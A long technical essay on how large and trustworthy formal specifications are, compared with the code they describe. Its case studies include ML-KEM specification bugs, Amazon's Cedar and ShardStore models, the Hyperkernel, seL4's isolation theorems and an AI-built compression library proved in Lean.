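The constant 1,664 is right for compression, which divides by 3,329, and somebody had apparently copied it into the decompression formula. For d = 1, the correct formula turns 0 and 1 into 0 and 1,665, while the specification turned them into 832 and 2,496. For d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software overstates the error when it claims that they differ on every input for every d that ML-KEM uses.

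The Rust code was correct in both ML-KEM cases, so a proof that it met the specification should have failed. But the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. It also accepted the false statement about 12-bit numbers unchecked, although Cryspen's documentation listed the file containing it as fully verified. The two wrong specifications remained in place for 18 months, until Kobeissi compared them with FIPS 203. Running the ML-KEM specification on official test data would almost certainly have exposed the missing transform too, since the transform changes nearly every encrypted message.

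Kobeissi's discovery is good evidence that experts can find mistakes by reading a specification next to its standard. It also means readers have to find out whether the proof has been run, which they can't learn from the specification alone.

Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan responded to the first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), writing that nobody had yet found bugs in the verified code. He stressed that parts of libcrux remain unverified and that the library is still young. His reply doesn't address the specification mistakes, which Symbolic Software published later the same day. His statement remains true of the two ML-KEM functions in a narrow sense, since their Rust code was correct, but Cryspen had not finished verifying them.

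Bhargavan's stronger evidence comes from HACL*. By 2026 it had 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to different platforms. In nine years, its developers found bugs in the specifications twice. Users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C, about 1% of the total. This supports his view that verification lets reviewers concentrate on a small part of the code, provided they know which part.

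flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen later issued its own security advisories for his findings with the severity ratings he had proposed. In March, Symbolic Software (2026) reported five more bugs in Cryspen's TLS software and its library for embedded devices. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptography, but says the two projects differ in how clearly they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically after each change.

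## Amazon's Cedar and S3: specifications that run and specifications that state properties

The specification of ML-KEM's sampling step is a small program, and people often choose to specify software this way. Such a program is an executable reference model, as is the slow square-root program that counts up from 0. A declarative specification, like the one-line definition of the square root, states properties of the results without giving a way to compute them.

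### One key-value store, specified twice

A key-value store keeps a value for each key, as a phone book keeps a number for each name. This executable model relies on Python's built-in dictionaries:

```
class Store:
    def __init__(self):
        self.data = {}
    def put(self, key, value):
        self.data[key] = value
    def get(self, key):
        return self.data.get(key)       # None if the key is absent
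    def delete(self, key):
        self.data.pop(key, None)
```

Five laws describe the same store declaratively, where s is any store:

```
get(k, empty)         = None
get(k, put(k, v, s))  = v
get(k, put(j, v, s))  = get(k, s)     if j ≠ k
get(k, delete(k, s))  = None
get(k, delete(j, s))  = get(k, s)     if j ≠ k
```

Reviewers can run the model. If they wonder whether deleting a key brings back an earlier value, they can store 5 and then 7 under "a", delete "a" and look it up. They can't run the laws, but each law states a property that they can judge separately. The fifth states that deleting one key never affects another. The model guarantees this too, but reviewers have to work it out from how dictionaries behave.

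A requirement is easier to leave out of the laws than out of the model. Without the third law, a store that erased all its other values whenever it saved a new one would satisfy the remaining four. To make the same mistake in the model, somebody would have to write code that empties the dictionary.

A program also needs more laws as it grows. If we add an operation that counts the keys, the model needs only `return len(self.data)`, but the laws must cover the initial count and how `put` and `delete` change it, which depends on whether the key was already there.

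Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, compared the two styles on a key-value map stored as a tree. Using a sorted list as the model, he specified the map completely with one property for each of its five operations. He also wrote sixteen laws, which were not guaranteed to be complete. Both sets exposed all eight bugs he had planted, but a comparison with the model took about 6 random tests on average to expose a bug, while a law took 56.

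His first attempt in each style was wrong. The model kept duplicate keys, and under one law the order of two insertions never mattered, which is false if both use the same key. He could make the law true by restricting it to different keys, but then it didn't cover the rule that the later value replaces the earlier one. When tested, the restricted law failed on one of the eight buggy versions, and a full law that covered equal keys failed on three.

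Models can also require too much. Suppose `keys` returns `list(self.data)`. Python lists the keys in the order they were first added, but a store built on a tree would probably list them alphabetically. Readers can't tell from the model whether the order is required or accidental. Northeastern University's *Implementations as Formal Specifications* warns that using a program as its own specification makes its accidental features as mandatory as the essential ones. A law can require only that the list contain every key once.

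### Cedar: a model with proved properties

Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application. Each rule, or policy, permits or forbids certain requests. In a to-do application, one policy might permit people to do anything with their own lists, and another might forbid interns to create lists. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe its specification, an executable model in Lean. Translated into Python, the part that combines the policies is:

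```
def authorize(request, entities, policies):
    forbids = satisfied("forbid", policies, request, entities)
    permits = satisfied("permit", policies, request, entities)
    if permits and not forbids:
        return "allow", permits
    return "deny", forbids
```

Applications use a separate implementation in Rust. These are the line counts, without tests:

| Component | Lean model | Production Rust | Model ÷ Rust |
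|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer (decide on requests) | 897 | 4,877 | 18% |
| Validator (checks policies for type errors) | 532 | 6,702 | 8% |
| Sets and maps | 244 | – | – |
| Parser (reads the text of policies) | – | 4,114 | – |
| Total | 1,673 | 15,693 | 11% |

The total makes the specification look slightly shorter relative to the code than it is, because the Rust code includes a parser and the model doesn't. Without the parser, the ratio is 14%. Somebody still has to read or test the parser, since a mistake in it could change what a policy means.

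The Rust code is longer partly because it contains optimisations and produces helpful error messages. But on random test inputs the model's median decision time was 6 microseconds and the Rust code's was 10, so the extra length doesn't seem to add much speed, unlike in Timsort. The team chose Rust for production because more programmers know it, it has more libraries, and C code generated from Lean would be hard to debug.

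The team also proved seven properties of the model. Four of them describe its decisions:

1. If a request satisfies any "forbid" policy, Cedar denies it.
2. If a request satisfies no "permit" policy, Cedar denies it.
3. If Cedar allows a request, the request satisfies some "permit" policy.
4. The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.

The others guarantee that policies the validator accepts never cause type errors, that every function finishes, and that Cedar can safely ignore policies irrelevant to a request. Ignoring those policies made decisions 10 to 18 times as fast in an experiment in *Cedar* (2024).

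Disselkoen and colleagues call the first four properties a declarative specification that complements the model. The third property restates the second, and none of the four requires Cedar to allow anything. A version of Cedar that denied every request would therefore satisfy all four, so they couldn't replace the model. If the validator also rejected every policy, this version would satisfy all seven properties. One more line would fix this for decisions by requiring Cedar to allow any request that satisfies a "permit" policy and no "forbid" policy. The model already includes this rule.

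The properties also depend on what "satisfies" means. If evaluating a policy causes an error, such as from a misspelled attribute name, Cedar ignores that policy. Cedar may therefore allow a request that a faulty "forbid" policy was meant to block. The first property still holds, because the request never satisfied the faulty policy. An administrator who had read only that "forbid" overrides "permit" could easily miss this. The validator can catch such errors in advance, but readers need the evaluator's definition to see why they should run the validator.

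The model had mistakes of its own. Attempts to prove its properties exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random tests that compared the model with the Rust code exposed others. For instance, the model rejected "::", which is a valid internet address.

In one case, the model and the Rust code disagreed about the length of a string. An "é" typed as an "e" followed by a separate accent is one character to a reader, two code points in Unicode and three bytes in UTF-8. The team dropped the feature because it confused users more than it helped them. Both versions were programs that had to return a number, so writing each one meant choosing a way to count, whether or not the programmer noticed the choice.

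The proofs cover only the model. Only tests connect the model to the Rust code, and they missed a bug in the code's implementation of the `in` operator, which checks whether somebody belongs to a group.

### S3's storage nodes: 450 lines for 44,048

Amazon S3 stores data for Amazon's cloud customers. ShardStore, the software that manages the disks in its storage servers, is a key-value store like the one above, but it has 44,048 lines of Rust. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) specify ShardStore with 450 lines of reference models, about 1% of the length of the code.

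ShardStore's index records where each piece of data is on disk. It is a log-structured merge tree, which collects changes in memory, writes them to disk in batches and merges the batches later. The index's model is a hash table, like a Python dictionary. ShardStore also moves data in the background to free space, but this operation does nothing in the model because it must not change what anyone can read.

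The 1% figure understates the specification's size, partly because the models leave so much out. They don't cover disk errors or running out of memory or disk space, and speed and availability were out of scope. Some operations that S3 uses to manage its servers had no complete model, and the team was still working on ways to check message parsing and business logic.

Some requirements are in the test code rather than the models. For example, after a simulated disk error, ShardStore may return no data but must never return wrong data. The models don't represent disk errors, so this rule is in the tests. The code that checks ShardStore against its models and other requirements is 8,422 lines long. Nobody has counted how many of those lines state requirements, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

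Crashes make the specification more complicated. ShardStore can accept a change before the data is safely on disk, and it gives the caller an object that later reports whether the data is safe. Suppose somebody stores 5 under "a", which ShardStore reports as safe, and then 8 under "b", which is not yet safe when the power fails. After the restart, "a" must be 5, but "b" may be 8 or missing. A dictionary allows only one outcome. Bornholt and colleagues therefore extended the models to define which recent changes a crash may undo, and they added two declarative properties:

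- **Persistence.** If ShardStore reported a change as safe before a crash, people can read it afterwards, unless a later safe change has replaced it.
- **Forward progress.** After an orderly shutdown, ShardStore reports every change as safe.

Without the second property, a store could lose all its data and still satisfy the first by never reporting anything as safe. Even together, the properties don't restrict what "b" contains if it had no earlier value. They would accept 99, so the extended model must rule that out. The team had no effective automated way to check crashes during concurrent operations.

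The checks stopped 16 faults from reaching production, two of them in the reference models. Two is a lot for models that make up 1% of the code, though too few to give a reliable fault rate. In one case, a model could use the same identifier for two storage locations, while other code assumed that identifiers were unique. Engineers could have written that assumption as a one-line law.

When AWS announced this work, it wrote that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. The ShardStore team avoided much of this difficulty by writing its models in Rust, the language its engineers already used. Unit tests use the models in place of real components, so engineers have a reason to keep the models up to date. People without a background in formal methods had written 18% of the models and test code by the time the paper appeared.

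### The Hyperkernel: properties above a model

Bornholt and colleagues had also begun to experiment with proofs about their models, and suggested proving that the index removes a key only when somebody deletes it. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, had already proved properties of this kind for a small operating system kernel with 7,419 lines of C and assembly. Their state-machine specification describes how each of 50 operations changes the kernel's state. It has 804 lines of Python, 11% as many as the kernel. A higher-level declarative specification has 263 lines, or 4%. An automatic prover checks that the C code refines the state machine and that the state machine satisfies the declarative properties.

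Take the operation `dup`. Programs refer to open files by numbers called file descriptors, and `dup` gives a program a second number for the same file. The kernel counts how many descriptors refer to each file, so that it knows when nobody is using the file any more. In simplified form, the state-machine specification is:

```
def dup(state, old, new):
    p = state.current_process
    if not (is_open(state, p, old) and is_unused(state, p, new)):
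        return "error"                   # and nothing changes
    f = state.file[p, old]
    state.file[p, new] = f               # both numbers now refer to f
    state.descriptors_used[p] += 1
    state.references[f] += 1
```

One declarative property applies to `dup` and every other operation:

```
for every file f:
    references[f] = the number of pairs (p, d) with file[p, d] = f
```

Suppose the specification writer and the C programmer both forgot the last line of `dup`. The code would still refine the specification. But if a program opened a file and duplicated its descriptor, two descriptors would refer to the file while the count stayed at 1. Closing one would reduce the count to 0, and the kernel might reuse the file's entry while the program still needed it. The declarative property would expose the mistake, because it would be false as soon as `dup` finished.

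Nelson and colleagues wanted the second layer because it is easy to make such mistakes when writing the state machine. The state machine leaves out memory layout and the undefined behaviour of C, but it still has to update every counter correctly. People find it hard to keep track of a rule that 50 operations must all obey, but they can more easily review the rule itself, such as "a process can write to pages only owned by itself".

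The second layer exposed three mistakes in the state machine. In one, some operations treated an entry in the file table as free if its count was 0, while others looked for a special file type, and the specification didn't always update both. Another let the kernel reclaim memory while a device's entry still referred to it. The C code had both of these mistakes too. A refinement proof can't expose a mistake that the code and the specification share, so these cases are strong evidence for checking a specification against separate properties.

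The 263 lines would not be enough by themselves. A kernel whose operations all returned an error and changed nothing would preserve every property, much as a version of Cedar that denied every request would satisfy the properties of its decisions. Properties that contradict each other would also pass, because no state could satisfy them. The researchers ruled out such a contradiction by constructing a state that satisfies all the properties.

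How much people have to read depends on what they want to know. To learn what `dup` does, they need the state machine. To learn only that one process can't overwrite another's memory, they can skip all of its 804 lines except the definition of the state, though they also need the function that relates that state to the kernel's real data. Proving properties of a model therefore catches mistakes in it and also lets some readers rely on a shorter text.

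### Specifications copied from code

A model that has to produce the right output for every input can turn into a second implementation. seL4's Haskell prototype came close, at 5,700 lines for a kernel of 8,700 lines. Hughes warns that if a model resembles the code too closely, both are likely to have the same bugs.

People disagreed about executable specifications long before these projects. In 1989 Hayes and Jones argued against them, because they restrict what a specification can express and can harm implementations. Fuchs (1992) defended them in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, arguing that checking a specification against what users want is extremely difficult and that running it gives users immediate feedback. CompCert's developers got some of the benefits of both approaches by writing rules for C and adding an interpreter that follows them.

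AI makes it easy to copy a specification from existing code. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, tested this on his own restaurant's payment software, whose main module has 2,725 lines. He asked seven AI models to derive its specification from the source code. In one format, they wrote a plain JavaScript function that takes the current state and an action and returns the new state. In another, they used TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how systems change. He then replayed 101 recorded steps of the software against each result.

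Plain functions scored best or tied for best with every AI model. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 96% with them and 80% with TLA+, while Claude Fable 5 scored 100% with both. This is weak evidence against TLA+, because most of the points the Claude models lost came from a mismatch between the usual way of writing TLA+ and the replay, which required a new state even when the system rejected an action.

A perfect score also has a drawback, because a function can match every step only if it repeats a mistake the software made. In some recorded runs, the software accepted $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked it as paid.

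Checking that a recorded payment covers the bill exposes it at once. Dubray checked short properties like this one against hand-built TLA+ models, totaling 530 lines, of the software and its surroundings. His audit found seven gaps in how the software handles failures, and these checks isolated five of them. In the most serious gap, staff cancel a sale while the payment request is still on its way. The customer can still pay by card, but the restaurant's system shows the sale as cancelled and keeps no record that would help recover the charge.

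Even these checks missed a mistake that was in both the code and the program Dubray used to imitate the payment company. Both had the wrong format for one of the company's error messages, which a single test against the company's own test service revealed. *HoldSpec* (2026), a machine-checked model of how card payments are reserved and later collected, treats its agreement with the real service as something to test.

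Dubray leaves open whether code is a good specification language, since AI models may do well with plain functions only because there is less to get wrong. Claude models both wrote and audited the payment software, so his results need independent replication.

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, recommends validating an executable model first and then generating the production code from it. This would leave one description to read instead of two, and Cedar's developers considered something similar before choosing Rust. Comparing Cedar's model with its code exposed mistakes in the model, but that check wouldn't work if the code were generated from the model. Separate properties like the Hyperkernel's would then matter even more.

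## Memory safety and isolation: short properties for large programs

The Hyperkernel's declarative properties are specific to that kernel, because they refer to its file table and memory pages. People can state a generic safety property once and require it of many different programs. The best-known example is memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory outside the data it is meant to use, and never uses data after giving it up. Another example is "the program never crashes". Isolation properties, such as "this program learns nothing about that one", are nearly as general, although somebody has to decide which parts of a system to keep apart.

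The same sentence can specify a property of a hundred-line program or a million-line one, so the specification-to-code ratio is of little use here. We need to know which definitions the sentence depends on and how much it leaves out.

### Rust's guarantee

The compiler for the language Rust checks memory safety each time it compiles a program. One part of it, the borrow checker, works out which code may use a piece of data and for how long. It rejects these lines:

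```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];          // points into the list
v.push(4);                  // may move the list elsewhere in memory
println!("{}", first);      // would read from the old place
```

A C compiler would accept the equivalent program, which might work for years until the list moved. The Rust programmer gets the check without having to write or read a specification. Galois sums up the guarantee as "this program will not generate memory errors".

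Galois credits the borrow checker with all of this, but some of it depends on checks made while the program runs. The compiler usually can't tell whether `v[i]` lies within the list, so the program checks before each access and stops with an error if it doesn't. A memory-safe program can therefore still crash, and sometimes crashing is how it avoids a memory error.

Some code can't pass these checks, such as a driver that writes to a fixed hardware address. Rust lets programmers mark it `unsafe`, which permits a few operations that the compiler doesn't check. All the unsafe code in a program and its libraries then belongs to the trusted base, along with the compiler. Reading only the marked lines isn't enough, as this example shows:

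```
pub struct Scores { data: Vec<u32>, len: usize }

impl Scores {
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<u32> {
        if i < self.len {
            Some(unsafe { *self.data.get_unchecked(i) })   // skips Rust's own check
        } else {
            None
        }
    }
    pub fn grow(&mut self) { self.len += 1; }
}
```

The function `grow` contains no unsafe code, but calling it may cause `get` to read past the end of the data, so a reviewer has to check every function that can change `len`.

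Memory safety would have helped with a bug described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). In an unverified configuration, a program could crash the kernel by sending an interrupt to a virtual processor that wasn't attached to anything, because the kernel then followed a null pointer. Safe Rust would have made the programmer decide what to do when the pointer was null. Java is memory-safe too, which is why Timsort threw an exception when its list of runs overflowed. In C, Timsort might have overwritten other data and kept running.

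Other failures can occur even in a memory-safe language. Cedar's production code is in Rust, and its `in` operator still gave wrong answers. KyberSlash leaked secrets through running time without any invalid memory access. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixes a crash on 32-bit Arm that occurred because the kernel performed a cache operation on a page without checking that it was still mapped. Rust's compiler doesn't track the processor's page tables, so it would probably have accepted the same mistake.

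seL4's correctness proof gives a rough idea of how far memory safety goes in a kernel. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation preserves, and sorted them into four categories. A type-safe language could have covered part of two categories, those about the layout of memory and the types of objects. Most of the effort went into another category, the invariants specific to how seL4 works.

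### From basic safety to full correctness

In 2016, Leroy drew a chart of verification tools. Automatic tools, which checked basic safety in programs of around a million lines, were at one end. One of them, Astrée, checks avionics software for run-time errors. Proof assistants, with which people proved full correctness for programs of around a hundred lines, were at the other end. Model checkers, which test whether a program can reach a bad state, and program provers, which check conditions that programmers attach to their code, were in between.

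Such a tool can have a one-sentence specification: if it reports no alarms, no execution of the program violates the safety property. Like CompCert's theorem, this sentence relies on a definition of the programming language, and the same definition can be used for many programs.

The chart was only a sketch even in 2016, since CompCert and seL4 each had about 10,000 lines. Programs at the far end of the chart have grown since then. HACL* now has 135,000 lines of generated code, and AI agents wrote and proved nearly all of Philipp's 77,700 lines. Heiser puts seL4's proofs at well over a million lines.

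As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main obstacle to full correctness. Galois expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck. It spent several years on a formal specification of the PDF format, but the result doesn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do. Most of the PDF files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid, and each reader repairs them differently.

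Memory safety avoids this problem. We can require that a PDF reader never write outside its own memory without deciding how it should interpret a damaged file. For software like this, a generic property may be the only one people can agree on.

### Noninterference

Suppose a password manager and a game run on the same computer, and the game must learn nothing from the password manager. We could require that the game never read the password manager's memory. But this is too weak, as microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) points out, because secrets can leak in other ways. Say both programs get memory from a shared pool with ten free pages, and the password manager runs this:

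```
if secret == 1:
    allocate_page()
```

The game then queries the kernel for the number of free pages. A count of 9 means the secret is 1, and a count of 10 means it is 0, so the game obtains the secret even though neither program has accessed the other's memory.

Noninterference rules this out by comparing two runs of the whole system:

```
for all states s and t, and every number of steps n:
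    if s and t look the same to the game,
    then they still look the same to the game after n steps
```

Here "look the same" means that the game's memory and registers have the same contents and that the programs run on the same schedule. Let s and t differ only in the secret, which is 0 in s and 1 in t, so that they look the same to the game at first. After the password manager has run and the game has made its query, the game's memory contains 10 in one run and 9 in the other, so this kernel violates noninterference. Giving each program its own pool would fix this.

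Neither run looks wrong by itself, because 9 and 10 are both correct answers. This makes noninterference harder to test than memory safety, where a single bad access shows a violation. But the definition doesn't mention memory pools, so it also covers channels that its author never thought of.

### The access policy and integrity

Most systems need some communication between their parts, so seL4's security theorems refer to an access policy, which lists what each component may do to the others. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, gives the example of a client and a server. The client sends requests through an endpoint, where threads exchange messages, and the server signals when it has finished. Apart from what each component may do to itself, this is the whole policy:

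```
client → shared memory:      read, write
client → request endpoint:   send
client → "done" signal:      receive
server → shared memory:      read, write
server → request endpoint:   receive
server → "done" signal:      notify
```

A state fits the policy if it gives no component more authority than the policy lists. A change respects the policy if the component that is running has the authority to make it. The theorems are:

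```
if    s fits the policy and the kernel goes from s to s′ in one step
then  the change from s to s′ respects the policy    (integrity)
and   s′ fits the policy                             (authority confinement)
```

The last line lets us apply the theorem again from s′, so the policy limits the whole run. In the example, the client can write to the shared memory but cannot change the server's private memory, whatever code it runs.

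A short policy is therefore useful for very large programs. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks and must keep the networks apart. The component that passes data along runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code. The theorem limits what this component can change, and nobody has to read those lines to establish the limit.

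The theorem doesn't limit every component, though, because it applies only when the running component has no control over any other. In this device, a small manager shuts down the Linux component and starts a fresh one whenever the user switches networks. The manager has access to both networks, so somebody has to verify its code separately.

### Confidentiality

seL4's confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference. It divides the system into partitions, which take turns on the processor in a fixed order, and derives from the access policy which partitions may pass information to which. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, prove the theorem by way of an equivalent condition on single steps:

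```
for every partition p and all reachable states s and t:
    if    s and t agree on everything p can observe,
    and   s and t agree on the scheduler's own records,
    and   either the policy forbids the running partition to inform p,
          or s and t agree on everything the running partition can observe,
    then  they still agree on everything p can observe after one step
```

Suppose p is the game, and the password manager is running under a policy that forbids it to pass information to the game. Then s and t may contain different passwords, but the game must not be able to observe any difference between them after the step. One step covers everything a partition does between two ticks of the timer. A partition can observe what it can read directly, plus whatever the kernel reads for it and reveals to it.

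The policy can also let information pass from a secret partition to a censor and from the censor to a public partition, but not directly from the secret partition to the public one.

The theorem holds only for systems configured in a particular way, and some of the conditions are hard to guess. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it is deleted. If two partitions have capabilities to the same object and one deletes its own, the result reveals whether the other still has one. The configuration must therefore keep a spare copy of every such capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one. Partitions also can't receive interrupts from devices, so their drivers must repeatedly check whether a device needs attention.

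### Skipping the functional specification

The seL4 team proved both security theorems about the abstract specification, which had 4,970 lines by 2013, and then carried them down to the C code:

1. The abstract specification has the security property.
2. Every behaviour of the C code is a behaviour of the abstract specification.
3. If a description has the property, so does everything that refines it.

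The C code therefore has the property. The third step doesn't hold for every definition of confidentiality, so the team chose one for which it does.

The conclusion doesn't mention what any system call does. If the abstract specification required the wrong error code for some call, the C code would return that wrong code, and the security theorem would still be true. A reader who cares only about isolation can treat the descriptions of the calls as an intermediate step, like CompCert's intermediate languages.

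Klein and colleagues write that "it is not enough to simply read the abstract specification" to convince oneself that seL4 enforces its security properties. A reader would have to consider every operation to find out what one thread can do to another. For instance, a thread can change another's status if it has a capability to that thread or sends a message that the other is waiting for.

However, the security theorems still depend on the specification's definition of the kernel's state, with its threads, capabilities and memory, because the policy refers to these. The reader also has to check several other definitions, and the dangerous mistake is different in each:

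| Definition | Mistake that the proof would not expose |
|---|---|
| When a state fits the policy | Asks too much, so the theorem covers few real systems |
| Which changes respect the policy | Permits too much |
| What a partition can observe | Includes something the partition should not learn |
| How the machine works | Leaves out a register or another channel |
| The policy for a particular system | Gives a component too much authority |

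The first definition is long, because a thread can have authority in many ways. It may hold a capability, have access through page tables, or be partway through sending a message, in which case the kernel doesn't check its permission again. Sewell and colleagues call the full definition "too detailed to describe here". The integrity proof would fail if the definition contained the most obvious mistake, which is to overlook one of the ways to change another component's data. A state could then fit a policy that forbids the change, and the kernel would make the change anyway.

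The theorems also assume that the initial state satisfies the kernel's invariants, so these must not contradict each other.

The integrity proof has 10,500 lines and the confidentiality proof 27,756, but neither figure measures how many lines of definitions a reader has to check. That number is probably well below 4,970, though much higher than one would guess from the statements above.

### Registers, caches and time

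An omission in the machine model can make the theorem weaker than it looks. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave a secret there for the next, and if the model didn't include those registers, the proof might still succeed.

Extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm meant dealing with registers of this kind. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported in 2026 that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for these processors, after finishing functional correctness and integrity. Barry (2026) explains that the proof covers two kinds of object that were new to the security proofs, virtual processors and floating-point units. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where they may remain after it switches to another program, so the proof needed new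 techniques. The short statement of confidentiality can stay the same on the new processors, but readers have to check that the model includes these registers.

The theorem barely covers timing. A partition can delay the start of the next partition's turn by making a system call just before its own turn ends. A program can also leave traces in the processor's caches that speed up or slow down another program's memory accesses. The kernel can't always prevent this. According to Sison (2026), an earlier study of Intel and Arm processors found that they had no way to clear some of the state inside a core, so some timing channels could not be closed. Sison and his colleagues are working to add protection against timing channels to the seL4 proofs. That will require a more detailed model of the hardware, so people will have more to read.

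### What the short statements are good for

A kernel that refused every request would satisfy integrity, confidentiality and memory safety, just as it would satisfy the Hyperkernel's declarative properties. Checking whether messages arrive or whether urgent threads run first still requires the functional specification or tests.

Even so, isolation covers a lot for its length because it limits the damage from any mistake in an untrusted component. Memory safety removes one class of mistakes but doesn't limit the effects of the rest. If the PDF reader misinterprets a file, memory safety doesn't help, but isolation at least keeps the error from affecting the password manager.

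European regulators may soon accept proofs of these properties as evidence. June Andronick, who runs the seL4 Foundation, reports on a draft standard for operating systems under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026). Earlier drafts didn't mention formal verification, so the makers of a verified kernel would have had to provide weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors or the use of a memory-safe language. The current draft includes her proposals for proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard is not yet final.

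Some properties proposed for AI-written code are of this general kind. Tegmark and Omohundro's example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, resembles seL4's integrity theorem in that it limits everybody's actions without describing what the software is for. Their property would also need an equivalent of seL4's access policy. Since seL4's theorems hold for any code in an untrusted component, they would hold for code that an AI wrote and nobody has read, but they would not show that this code does its job.

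## A compression library in Lean: counting what a theorem depends on

seL4's isolation theorems are short because most of what they depend on is defined elsewhere. Compression has a simpler theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, so it is easier to list everything behind it.

lean-zip is a compression library in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. It supports DEFLATE, the format inside ZIP and gzip files. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had Claude build it with little guidance, and de Moura describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The last step, unfinished in February 2026, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent. According to CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future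 of Software*, the work took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months.

In more familiar notation, the main theorem was:

```
if    data has fewer than 2³⁰ bytes
then  decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
```

The level controls how hard the program tries to save space, and "ok" means that it finished without an error. De Moura explains that the size limit only helped Claude complete the proof. By June, Lean was presenting a version in which the caller chooses the limit:

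```
if    size(data) ≤ limit
then  decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = ok(data)
```

A limit like this can protect against zip bombs, small files that expand until they exhaust a computer's memory. But the theorem covers only data within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would satisfy it too. Ruling that out takes another line:

```
if decompress(file, limit) = ok(data) then size(data) ≤ limit
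```

### Satisfying the theorem without compressing anything

This program satisfies the round-trip theorem, and the extra line would need only a size check:

```
compress(data, level)   = data
decompress(file, limit) = ok(file)
```

We can't exclude it by requiring the output to be smaller than the input, because no lossless compressor can shrink every file. There are more files of 1,000 bytes than shorter files, so if a compressor shrank them all, at least two would share a compressed form.

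Even a faulty compressor can satisfy the theorem if it checks its own work. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, describe a wrapper that does this. In Python, it is:

```
def safe_compress(data):
    packed = compress(data)
    if decompress(packed) == data:
        return b"1" + packed
    return b"0" + data                 # store the original instead

def safe_decompress(file):
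    if file[:1] == b"1":
        return decompress(file[1:])
    return file[1:]
```

If `compress` garbles a photo, the wrapper detects the error and stores the photo uncompressed. Nobody has to read `compress` or `decompress`, provided that both always finish and `decompress` always returns the same output for the same file. The wrapper is therefore nearly as useful as lean-zip's proof to someone who only wants their own data back, though it has to decompress everything once.

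Senjak and Hofmann object that people may need to open an archive in 50 years, when no computer can run the old decompressor, and would then need a description of the format. People also need one today to exchange files between programs, because the round-trip theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced. A decompressor could reject every ZIP file from another program and still satisfy the theorem.

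### Adding the format

Suppose `valid(file, data)` means that the file is a correct DEFLATE encoding of the data. Leaving out the size limit, we can then require:

```
valid(compress(data, level), data)
if valid(file, data) then decompress(file) = ok(data)
if no data makes valid(file, data) true, then decompress(file) = error
```

The round-trip theorem follows from the first two lines. The copying program fails because most files aren't valid DEFLATE. A compressor could still pass without compressing anything, because DEFLATE allows blocks that contain the original bytes after a short header. Benchmarks are still needed to measure how much space the program saves.

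The statement has grown by only a line or two, but `valid` has to define the whole format. DEFLATE replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. A file can store just the length of each code, and the decompressor works out the codes from the lengths. The standard has two rules for this. Codes of the same length must be consecutive and in the order of their symbols, and shorter codes must come before longer ones. If "a" has a code of length 1 and "b", "c" and "d" have codes of length 3, these rules alone allow two answers:

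| Symbol | Intended code | Also satisfies both rules |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 100 | 101 |
| c | 101 | 110 |
| d | 110 | 111 |

The bits 101 mean "c" in one version and "b" in the other. Senjak and Hofmann's definition has four conditions, one of which forbids gaps like the unused 100 in the last column. They proved that these conditions allow only one set of codes for any list of lengths.

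Besides defining these codes, `valid` has to cover three kinds of block, references that cross from one block into another, and codes that are themselves compressed. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes cases that the standard leaves open, and a formal definition has to settle these or deliberately leave them open too. The full definition probably takes a few hundred lines, about as many as a simple decompressor.

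A proof that the compressor and decompressor are inverses doesn't show that this definition of the format is right. An early version of Senjak and Hofmann's specification was wrong about which bits may follow one of the codes for the length of a repeated string. They point out that a definition different from everybody else's would still describe a lossless format. They therefore derived a runnable program from the specification and tested it against zlib.

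Statements about parts of a format can also grow quickly. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format. Its theorem about the function that builds one decoding table takes ten lines. The table must have the right size and the right number of rows for each symbol. Every row must lead to a valid next row, and for each symbol that occurs, exactly one of its rows must lead to any given next row.

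These four conditions are useful for a fast decoder, but they don't determine the format. If we swapped two rows of the table, all four would still hold, but the decoder would misread files written by other programs. The developer also tests the function against three sample tables from the standard, and those tests would catch most such mistakes.

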